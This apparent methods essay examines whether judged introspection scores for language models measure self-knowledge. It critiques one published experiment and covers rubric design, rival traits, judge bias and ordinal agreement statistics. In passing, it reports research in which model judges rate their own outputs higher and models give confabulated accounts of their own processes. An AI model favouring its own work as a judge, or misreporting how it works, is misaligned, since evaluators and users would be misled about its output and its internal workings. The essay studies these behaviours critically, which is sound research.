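# Testing whether judged introspection scores in language models measure anything distinct

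## What a judged introspection score is and what it could be measuring

A judged introspection score is a rating of how much self-knowledge or self-awareness a language model's answer shows. The rater can be a person or a second language model, called a "model judge", that uses a written rubric. The answer is usually a self-report, meaning anything the first model says about its own states, traits or behaviour. GPT, Claude and Gemini models all produce self-reports readily, and rating them gives researchers numbers to average and compare. These numbers may or may not measure introspection, in the sense of a model having some access to what goes on inside it. Psychologists have worked on the general question of what a test score measures since at least the 1950s.

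### A score from 1 to 5

In Experiment 4 of *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models fifty paradoxical tasks. One was to prove that 1+1=3 while confirming that this is false arithmetic. Each task ended with a request to reflect on whether the puzzle influenced "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance, if at all". A model judge then scored the reflection from 1 to 5 for self-awareness.

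The conditions differed in what came before the task. In the experimental condition, the model received a self-referential prompt with instructions to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. In one control condition it had to write a history of the Roman Empire, and in another it had to generate ideas about consciousness as a concept. The third control, "zero-shot", had no opening prompt.

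Average scores were lowest in the history control, followed by the conceptual control, the zero-shot control and the self-referential condition. The self-referential condition scored higher than the history control (t = 18.06), the conceptual control (t = 14.90) and the zero-shot control (t = 6.09). A t statistic is a difference between means divided by its standard error, and at these values chance is very unlikely to explain any of the differences. The tests have 399 degrees of freedom, which for a paired comparison means 400 pairs of answers, but seven models and fifty tasks give only 350. An eighth model would account for the other 50, but the paper shows answers from only seven and does not explain the discrepancy.

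If each t was computed from 400 pairs, dividing it by the square root of 400 gives differences of roughly 0.90, 0.75 and 0.30 standard deviations of the paired differences. The effect is about three times as large against the history control as against no opening prompt. Both controls with an opening prompt scored below the control without one, so part of the two larger gaps comes from the control prompts lowering scores. A page of Roman history might do this by putting a model into an expository register that carries over into the next answer, though the experiment doesn't test this.

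Under the rubric in the paper's Appendix B, the judge evaluated "whether the speaker reports a present, first-person felt state". An answer with "purely external/conceptual/disclaimers" got a 1. A 5 required a "rich felt state" and "explicit awareness of subjective attention/effort/conflict now". The score does not depend on whether the report is true, so a model with no felt conflict gets a 1 for correctly saying so but could get a 5 for writing a vivid paragraph about mental strain.

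A further problem is probably more serious for this experiment. The self-referential prompt told models to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", and the rubric gives a "mostly conceptual or third-person" answer only a 2. A model that keeps following its opening instructions will therefore avoid the wording that lowers its score. Two of the published answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the puzzle about an object both infinitely large and smaller than a grain of sand, illustrate this. After the self-referential prompt, it wrote "A pull. A tightening. Not quite conflict." In a control condition, it wrote that the declaration "does provoke a minor sense of dissonance", which it then resolved by redefining terms. Both answers report some dissonance, and the control answer arguably admits it more plainly, but the first is much closer to the style the rubric describes.

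Berg and colleagues mention consistency checks across repeated runs, which gave stable score distributions. They report no human ratings, no second judge and no control for length, and they do not name the model that did the judging. Two runs can produce the same number of 4s and 5s while assigning them to different answers, so stable distributions are only limited evidence that the scoring is consistent.

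So a high score on this scale, or on one like it, could reflect several things:

- The model has an internal state that corresponds to conflict, and its report accurately reflects that state. This is the reading that the scale's name invites.
- The model has a good general theory of AI systems and is applying it to itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when the question was about them than when it was about AI agents in general.
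- The answer is in the first person. "I notice a tension" sounds more introspective than "the puzzle contains a tension", even if nothing else differs.
- The answer is long, which leaves more room for the phrases that a rubric mentions.
- The answer hedges. This could push either way: one rater may take "I can't be sure what I'm feeling" for unusual self-awareness, and another, using the rubric above, may file it under disclaimers.
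- The judge likes the answer overall and marks it up on whatever scale is in front of it.

Several of these can be true of the same answer. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) concede in a web summary of their work that the reports could be sophisticated simulation or implicit mimicry of training data. The scores have this problem and a further one, because a judge turns each report into a number.

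### Three definitions of introspection

How many items on that list count as introspection depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about it.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) gives the most permissive definition in this literature: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state to the report. The paper applies this definition to two self-reports from Google's Gemini. In the first, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of doing that, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the whole account to mimicry of human writers. The second report was about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's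 word choices are. With the setting low, Gemini noted that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and concluded that its temperature was relatively low. Comșa and Shanahan count this report as introspective because the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report a fever. The fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. Their own definition requires privileged access, meaning information that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. More exactly, the process has to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or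 less.

Gemini's temperature report looks weak by this standard. Song and colleagues found that four newer models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. The models were also no more accurate about their own temperature than other models that judged it from the same sentence.

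Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had already built a test around a similar idea. They define a model as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. They trained Llama 70B to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output, and trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, with an accuracy advantage of 17%, but self-prediction failed on more complex tasks such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as a model's hidden reasoning about its own policy (its tendencies to respond in certain ways) and reports privileged access in frontier models. But a more recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results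 on privileged access mixed.

The third kind of definition is about representation. Comșa and Shanahan quote one from the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, for whom introspection is a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way it can use to control behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, puts a representation requirement at the end of a list of four criteria:

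1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to is accurate without being grounded.
3. Internality: the influence does not run through the model's own earlier output. This excludes the temperature case.
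4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it. If stimulation pushes a model towards the word "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", it may only have blurted the word out.

Researchers still use this list. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four criteria, whereas *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that match behaviour and are causally grounded.

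Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain why representation is a stronger requirement than privileged access. Everything a language model does, including judging whether a film review is positive, is a computation over hidden states, but nobody thinks judging film reviews is introspection. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal signal passes a threshold. The rule would be accurate and causally grounded but would not represent its own state as such.

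### What a rater can see in the text

A rater, human or model, who sees only the answer cannot check grounding, privileged access or representation. Grounding concerns what the model would have written had its state been different, but one answer comes from only one state. Lindsey tested grounding by adding the activity pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activations and looking for a change in the report. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an added pattern. Checking privileged access requires comparing the model with a second predictor that has the same evidence. Even a perfect record of correct answers would not establish representation, since, as Singh and colleagues argue, a first-order and a second-order process can produce identical self-reports.

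A rater can sometimes refute a report. For example, anyone who knows how Gemini works can reject the claim about reading aloud. But neither a model judge nor a careful human expert can confirm the causal link, the privileged access or the representation from the words alone. Lindsey makes roughly the same point, that conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation (sincere-sounding invention).

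Lindsey did use a model judge, but the experimenter knew which concept was in the activations. The judge only had to check whether the answer reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, named the right concept, and made sense. That is closer to marking against an answer key, and a later section covers such checks. Lindsey also warns that anything in an answer beyond the detection and the name may be embellishment, such as a description of the injected thought as "overly intense". Yet Berg and colleagues' rubric gives its highest scores to vivid detail of that sort.

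### The vocabulary of validity

In psychology, a construct is the property that a score is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define it as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. In their example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations, such as academic ambition, become relevant. The claim then needs evidence that the test correlates with things anxiety should be related to and not with things it shouldn't. Similarly, the t of 18.06 is a valid result about the scores, but the claim that they measure introspection needs further evidence of this kind.

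Reliability is how far scores repeat across raters, occasions or items, whatever they measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). Running the same judge twice on the same answer gives two nearly identical measurements, so their agreement is evidence of reliability, and it misses variation in the answers. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) compared the claims in repeated answers to the same question and found that they varied most after self-referential prompts, less for unresolvable philosophical questions and least for questions with a checkable answer. A model's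 score could therefore change from one day to the next even if the judge always gave the same answer the same score.

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that human and model-judge ratings of a related trait, responsiveness, correlated .59 across the 25 models. An introspection study would need the same kind of correlation for introspection ratings, but it would not be sufficient, since people and model judges can agree by responding to the same surface features.

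Discriminant validity is evidence that a score is separable from measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Its subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, no higher than they did with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate trait. An introspection score that correlated as strongly with ratings of eloquence as with other measures of introspection would fail for the same reason. Researchers who use language models as measuring instruments seldom test for discriminant validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found 42 measurement tasks with some attempt at validation in the studies it reviewed. Researchers examined only one aspect of validity for 28 of them, and convergent validity was the most common aspect examined.

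Method variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from how they were measured. The oldest example is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every separate rating. Campbell and Fiske cite 1920 ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated .63 with quality of voice, though the two traits were probably not that closely related in the teachers themselves. A model judge that scores introspection, honesty and clarity in one pass could easily show the same effect.

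Campbell and Fiske add that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester intends to measure. This seems important for Experiment 4. If the aim were to measure how much a model writes in the language of present, first-person feeling, the style of its answers would be the trait and the rubric would be a reasonable instrument. If the aim is to measure self-knowledge, that style is method variance.

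The last distinction is between the response level, which compares single answers, and the model level, which compares each model's average. The same two variables can be related in opposite ways at the two levels. For example, longer answers could score higher within every model, while the models that write the longest answers on average have the lowest average scores. Model size is a particular problem at the model level. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for extracting capabilities from benchmark results often produce something close to a proxy for size. Berg and colleagues report that newer and larger models within each family had higher self-awareness scores in the experimental condition. Those scores would therefore probably correlate across models with anything else that improves with scale,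 including writing ability.

The levels also differ in how much evidence they provide. In the study of 25 models, the correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings of responsiveness was .30 with length and formatting held constant, which was not statistically significant (p = .18). The same correlation across 2,500 independent answers would be highly significant. Experiment 4 has hundreds of answers, but they come from about seven models, and answers from one model are not independent of each other. Its large t statistics are therefore much better evidence about those models than about language models in general.

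## Designing the ratings: rubric, rival traits, raters and sample

Many of the problems with Experiment 4 come from choices Berg and colleagues made before the judge scored anything, such as the wording of the rubric and the use of a single judge. Statistical analysis afterwards can do little to correct these problems.

### Writing a rubric that can fail

How accurate a model's self-report is and how reflective it sounds are different constructs and need different rubrics. Suppose a model writes, "I notice that I tend to pick the first option in a list." A rater can judge how reflective this sounds from the sentence alone, but judging its accuracy also requires a record of what the model picks when an experimenter shuffles the options. If the model picks the first of four options 24% of the time, the sentence is false and should get a low accuracy score. A rubric for accuracy therefore needs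 an answer key, or at least a "can't tell" option for claims that nobody has checked. Without either, raters will probably fall back on how the answer sounds.

A small independent replication of Lindsey's experiment shows how easily the two constructs get mixed up. Its developer added concepts such as "ocean" to the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and built a model judge that was given the added concept. An answer passed if it hinted at the right concept and showed explicit meta-awareness, with a phrase such as "I notice". The developer labelled 192 answers by hand, with some help from Claude. On 105 held-out answers, the judge matched 88% of the pass labels and 96% of the fail labels.

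This is good agreement, but the labels followed the same rule as the judge. The developer had at first passed some answers just for containing words related to the concept. When the judge disagreed, the developer changed those labels to "fail" because the answers had no statement of awareness. The agreement may show only that the judge recognises the wording the developer was looking for. The control trials, which had no added concept, are a better test of accuracy, because a model that reports something unusual there is wrong.

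The treatment of disclaimers caused a larger problem when the developer moved on to bigger models. The judge failed any answer such as "As an AI, I don't experience thoughts", even on control trials, where no concept had been added and such an answer is arguably correct. The 32-billion-parameter model gave these answers in about 65% of control trials. Its net score (the pass rate with an added concept minus the failure rate without one) was −49 percentage points with the disclaimers included and +20 with them excluded, so whether the model seemed able to detect anything depended on this one rule.

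*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons* (Pita, 2026) calls a judge "theory-naive" if it assigns codes using surface features that correlate with a construct, without testing what the theory of the construct requires. Agreement with human coders cannot reveal this, because a good enough correlate produces the same codes. In an example Pita cites, four language models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the models' errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed, in one case strongly enough to reverse the sign of a relationship.

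Pita's remedy is to split the construct into yes/no questions, require the judge to quote the words that support each answer, and combine the answers by a stated rule. Some questions test whether the construct is there at all (detection), and others separate it from its neighbours (distinction). A constructed version for introspective accuracy could be:

1. Does the answer make a claim about the model that wrote it?
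2. Is the claim about this model in particular, and not about language models in general?
3. Is the claim specific enough for some observation to show that it is false?
4. Does the claim match the record of the model's behaviour or internal state?

An answer passes only if the judge says yes to all four questions. "I notice a tension" passes the first question but fails the third, unless the experimenter has an independent measure of tension. The judge can't settle the fourth by quoting the answer, so separating the questions also shows where the judge needs outside information.

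It's less clear that the method removes shortcuts. A judge could still answer a single question by relying on something correlated with what it asks about, then quote a plausible phrase in support. As a further check, Pita proposes fitting a rule that predicts the human codes from the yes/no answers and comparing its weights with the theory. If nearly all the weight fell on a question about first-person wording, the human coders might have been scoring wording too. Pita presents no new data and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which applies the method to a Portuguese model, states that it does not establish criterion or predictive validity. A decomposed rubric would still need checking against behaviour.

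Rubrics can also have more ordinary defects. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine, and Berg and colleagues' rubric plausibly has three of them. The word "rich" is subjective. The top score combines a felt state with awareness of attention, effort or conflict, so raters have no instruction for scoring an answer that has only one of these. The rubric is also "hackable", since a model can earn a high score by adopting a style.

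Asking another model to proofread the rubric is a weak safeguard. Aich and colleagues gave 540 rubrics, most with a planted defect, to Claude Opus 4.8. It correctly diagnosed 56.7% of them and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. They also tested rubrics with plausible impostors, such as criteria from a neighbouring domain, which should score lower than the real ones. A similar check for introspection would be to have the judge score passages in which a character in a novel eloquently examines their own mind. If the rubric is meant to measure accuracy about a model, these passages should score badly.

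The score's name needs the same care. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records unless there is evidence for something stronger. In Lin's worked example, "LLM selfhood" becomes "self-referential response consistency". By this rule, the score in Experiment 4 would be called something like "present-tense felt-state language", which the rubric supports, rather than "self-awareness".

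### Rival traits and predicted relations

A study of discriminant validity needs to compare introspection with other traits that a rater could mistake for it. There's little point in showing that introspection scores are unrelated to knowledge of French. Based on the possible explanations for a high score in Experiment 4, candidates are verbosity, hedging, emotional expression, fluency and overall quality.

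Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should set out the whole network of predicted relations between constructs before any test. Here, that means also predicting how each trait relates to introspection before collecting ratings. The argument builds on Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should correlate with working memory scores and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the scores of many models show a different pattern, either the test or the theory needs revision. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since benchmark design is still immature.

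Others disagree about whether such a network is the right foundation. On the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores, which no correlation can show, however large. Freiesleben replies that this standard is too demanding for language models, because interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. That reply is reasonable for reasoning but seems weaker for introspection, because grounding is itself a causal requirement and Lindsey's experiment tested it directly. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead focus on whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in defining the construct, and even Kane accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a network.

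For reasoning, Freiesleben can borrow a mature theory of human abilities. Introspection in language models has no equivalent, and the disagreement over definitions suggests that one isn't close. A short list of predictions is still much better than none, because it gives the score a chance to be wrong. The predictions in this constructed table assume that the score is meant to measure accuracy:

| Rival trait | Why it could pass for introspection | A second way to measure it | Prediction |
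| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | More room for phrases in the rubric | Word count | Short and long versions of the same claim score the same |
| Hedging | Doubt can look like careful self-observation | Count of phrases such as "I can't be sure" | Hedges raise the score only where the model's record is mixed |
| Emotional expression | Feeling words suggest inner access | Count of emotion words | No relation on questions about choices or habits |
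| Fluency | Polished prose can seem insightful | Grammatical errors per 100 words | Weak positive relation at most |
| Overall quality | A general impression affects every rating | People's choices between pairs of answers | Weaker relation than with a behavioural test |

Hedging is difficult to control for because it is sometimes accurate. A model that chooses the cautious option half the time is right to say that it isn't sure what it would do. Removing all variation due to hedging would therefore remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

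### Methods with different sources of error

Comparing methods is informative only if they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Two model judges, though cheap and easy to run, tend to go wrong for similar reasons even when they come from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far short. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items with labels from 100 people each. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converted the overlap into an effective number of judges:

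n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, two typical judges from this panel count as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same φ would never raise the effective number above 2.6. The effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

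Switching to a different kind of judge model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Neither study used introspection ratings, but the overlap could easily be as large there, since judges with similar training may give high ratings to the same reflective prose.

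Adding human raters is better, but people and models can make the same mistake. Pita cites a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-date transcripts for romantic attraction. The two sets of scores correlated .21 to .35 with each other but only about .12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the human raters apparently took negation as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

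A behavioural test avoids this problem because it doesn't involve reading the self-report. Suppose a model reports that it would usually choose the safer of two investments. The judge scores the report, and a script counts what the model chooses in 100 such decisions. Any bias the judge has toward vivid or modest prose can affect its score but not the count. The wording of the decisions may affect the model's choices, but this error has little to do with the judge's, so agreement between the two measures is much less likely to come from shared error. The count can't show privileged access on its own.

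A full study would measure introspection with a model judge, human raters and a behavioural test. The rival traits have no comparable behavioural test, but the counts in the table can serve a similar purpose. Some of the counts are poor measures (a word list will miss many hedges). The counts are useful mainly because a judge's general impression can't influence them.

### Who rates what

Every rater should score every answer. If one judge scores only Claude's answers and another only GPT's, a difference in averages could come from the models or from one judge being stricter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a good template. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same ten models then each judged all 300 selections three times, with the order of the traits and ingredients shuffled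 in every run.

Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on a 7-point scale. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the difference may reflect quality rather than favouritism. Chae and colleagues could see this only because all ten judges had scored those selections. After adjustment for severity and quality, judges preferred their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. This preference disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that had put at least 81% of their ratings for every trait on two adjacent scores. A pilot with a few dozen answers would identify such judges before the main study.

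Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. In a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges scored identical selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label read "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another language model. Blinding is harder with self-reports because models often mention their own names, which the experimenter has to replace with a neutral word. Raters also shouldn't see the prompt if it reveals the experimental condition.

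Hiding the models' names probably won't stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this bias in eight judges that ranked medical answers without names. Showing the names reduced it by about 8%. The judges may recognise their own style or just prefer it. The safest option is to leave a judge's ratings of its own answers out of the main analysis.

Each trait should be scored in its own call, a fresh request to the judge with the answer and one rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main procedure because of earlier work on halo in human and model ratings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related risk, an earlier score left in the prompt. Separate calls can also affect the ratings, though. In research that Pita reviews, when GPT-4 was asked about one moral theme at a time, it found only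 about 15% of the comments that people had coded as being about authority. When it saw all the themes together, it applied the code far too often. Researchers should therefore run part of the sample both ways and report any difference.

### Which answers, and how many

Length and accuracy need to vary independently. In a natural sample, models that report more accurately may also write longer answers, so a judge that responds only to length will seem to be judging accuracy. One solution is to prepare four versions of each report, with a short and a long version of both an accurate and an inaccurate account. The longer versions should add words but no new claims. The section on style effects discusses the difficulty of writing these versions without changing anything else.

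The questions need checkable answers. Lin recommends questions tied to observable behaviour over abstract self-description. "Which of these two would you choose?" is therefore better than "What is it like to be you?", even though the second question produces more impressive answers.

A judge can give the same answer different scores, even at a temperature of zero, so each answer needs repeated scoring. Lin suggests setting a target for precision, such as a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 on a five-point scale, and repeating the scoring until the average reaches it. If one answer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, this would take about 24 runs. That is practical for a pilot, and the pilot's results can guide the number of repeats in the main study.

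If the claim is about models, the number of models matters more than the number of answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, uses a standard formula for clustered samples to explain why. Answers from the same model get similar ratings, so the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between ratings of answers from the same model. In a hypothetical case with 20 models, 100 answers from each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the 2,000 answers carry about as much information about the overall average as 96 independent ones.

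With 20 models, a correlation between model averages has a sample size of 20. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%, and it gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. Even with a correct test, an estimate from few models would be imprecise. If judged introspection correlated .50 with behavioural accuracy across 25 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .13 to .75, and with 50 models from .26 to .68. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several versions of Claude or Qwen are not independent draws from all possible models.

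### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

With six traits, several raters and two levels of analysis, some correlation will almost certainly look encouraging. Researchers should therefore write down beforehand which results would make them give up the claim that the score measures introspection. In a constructed study, these could be:

- Long inaccurate reports score at least as high as short accurate ones.
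- The judge's introspection scores correlate as strongly with its own fluency scores as with the behavioural test.
- Human and model raters agree with each other, but neither predicts behaviour better than word count does.

The plan should also fix the unit of analysis, the number of repeats and the agreement statistic, since different statistics can make the same ratings look quite different. It should include a category for inconclusive results, because an interval as wide as .13 to .75 doesn't confirm or refute much.

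It also helps to decide in advance what to do if the ratings fail validation. Adjusting the rubric until the numbers improve is fine in a pilot, but it makes the main study worthless as a test. Lin recommends renaming or refining a construct that fails validation. Researchers can still change the rubric, but they then need to test the new version on fresh answers.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a checklist of 45 questions for studies that use model judges. Several would have been useful in the examples above. One covers the judge's family, version and access date, which Berg and colleagues do not give. Others cover whether the test set includes hard cases, whether the criteria changed after tuning and what the stopping criterion was. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all, which is a reasonable question about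 "self-awareness". A completed checklist can help readers notice that the labels and the judge used the same rule, but it doesn't make a score valid.

### A light design and a full one

The full design takes a lot of work. A hypothetical study with 50 models, 20 answers from each, six traits, three model judges and three repeats would need 54,000 judge calls, which is manageable. But three human raters would also have to provide 18,000 ratings, which would take 150 hours in total at 30 seconds each. The behavioural tests would take additional time.

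Many studies can use a simpler design. Lin argues that stronger claims need stronger evidence, so using a model to code text requires much less validation than saying that a model has a psychological property. Pita similarly accepts that some constructs, such as positive or negative sentiment, can be read so directly from the text that splitting them up adds nothing. If the claim is only that one prompt produces more felt-state language than another, a light design should be enough. Two people could label 200 answers without seeing the model's name or the condition. The researchers could then compare the judge with these labels on a held-out half and check whether word count explains the difference between the prompts.

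Lin calls it a category error to validate a judge at the light level and then make the larger claim, and the replication with the Qwen model came close to doing this. The judge's agreement with the hand labels supports using it to find statements of awareness in text, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models making those statements are introspecting.

For a new score, it is still sensible to start with the light design, plus 50 sets of the four short and long versions. This takes perhaps a few days, and if the long inaccurate reports score highest, there is no reason to run the rest.

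## Measuring agreement on an ordinal scale

A rating from 1 to 5 is an ordered category. A 4 is higher than a 3, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between a 1 and a 2. Nobody knows how much self-awareness each step on Berg and colleagues' scale represents, or whether the steps are equal.

An agreement statistic that ignores the order of the scores treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Statistics based on averages or squared differences take the order into account, but they assume that the steps between scores are equal.

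### A worked example

In this constructed example, raters A and B score 100 answers for self-knowledge on a 3-point scale:

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gives 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| A gives 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers with the same score from both raters: (40 + 15 + 15) / 100 = .70.

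Some of these matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned scores at random while keeping their overall shares of 1s, 2s and 3s. Both raters give 50% 1s, 30% 2s and 20% 3s, so p_e = .50² + .30² + .20² = .38. Kappa is therefore (.70 − .38) / (1 − .38) = .52.

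Quadratically weighted kappa also corrects for chance, but it counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The raters are one point apart on 30 answers and never two points apart, so the observed value is .30 × 1² = .30. With random scoring, they would be one point apart on 42% of answers (2 × .50 × .30 + 2 × .30 × .20) and two points apart on 20% (2 × .50 × .20). The expected value is .42 × 1² + .20 × 2² = 1.22, and κ_w = 1 − .30 / 1.22 = .75.

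Exact agreement does not correct for chance, and random scoring would already reach .38. Kappa makes that correction but treats all disagreements alike, although every disagreement here was by a single point. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it reaches .75 even though the raters disagreed on three answers in ten. None of the three statistics shows which scores the raters disagreed on. A gave 30 answers a 2, and B agreed on only 15 of them. If a 2 is supposed to separate ordinary self-description from real self-knowledge, this is probably the most important fact in the table.

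### More raters, averages and hidden scales

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, compares two raters. With more than two, researchers often average it over all pairs, as *ValueBlindBench* (2026) does for three judges, while noting that the average is only a summary convention. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and copes with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average observed disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. To find the distance between two categories, the ordinal version adds the number of ratings that lie between them to half the ratings in each of the two, so the steps needn't be equal. It then squares the total. The example has 200 ratings, of which 100 are 1s, 60 are 2s and 40 are 3s. The squared distance from 1 to 2 is (50 + 30)² = 6,400, and from 2 to 3 it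 is (30 + 20)² = 2,500. From 1 to 3 it is (50 + 60 + 20)² = 16,900. This gives D_o = 1,530, D_e = 5,628 and α = .73. A disagreement between a 1 and a 2 counts more than twice as much as one between a 2 and a 3 because the raters gave more 1s than 3s.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the scores as numbers and compares the variance between answers with the variance due to error. It has several forms, and a paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the form has left out something important. For a single rater, the two main forms are:

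consistency = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_error)

absolute agreement = σ²_answers / (σ²_answers + σ²_raters + σ²_error)

σ²_raters is the variance between the raters' average scores, and only the absolute form is lower when one rater is stricter than another. For the average of k raters, the rater and error terms are divided by k. In the example, both raters have the same average, so the two forms are nearly equal. With σ²_answers = .465 and σ²_error = .152, the ICC is .75 for one rater and .86 for the average of two. The averaged score is more reliable, although the raters agree no more than before.

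The consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC can differ a lot. Suppose rater A gives each score from 1 to 4 to 25 answers, and rater B scores every answer one point higher. The consistency ICC is 1.00, whereas the absolute-agreement ICC is .72 and quadratically weighted kappa is .71. Exact agreement is zero, and unweighted kappa is −.23. B's leniency does no harm if a study only needs to rank answers, but it would invalidate a comparison in which A rated the self-referential condition and B rated the control.

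The polychoric correlation assumes that each rater forms a continuous impression of an answer and uses cut-points to turn it into a score. It also assumes that the two impressions follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ:

P(A gives i, B gives j) = P(A's impression lies between a_(i−1) and a_i, and B's lies between b_(j−1) and b_j)

The a's and b's are the raters' cut-points, and the estimate is the ρ that best reproduces the table. In the example, half of the scores are 1s and 80% are 1s or 2s, so both raters have cut-points at 0 and 0.84 standard deviations. The best-fitting ρ is about .87, higher than the other single-rater figures because it describes the raters' unrecorded impressions, before they were rounded into three categories. Differences in strictness do not affect ρ, because they only move the cut-points.

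| Statistic | Value in the example | Question it answers | Effect of skewed ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | .70 | How often do the scores match? | Rises, since more scores match by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | .52 | How much better than chance is that? | Often falls steeply |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | .75 | How close are the scores, with large gaps counting most? | A few extreme answers can decide the result |
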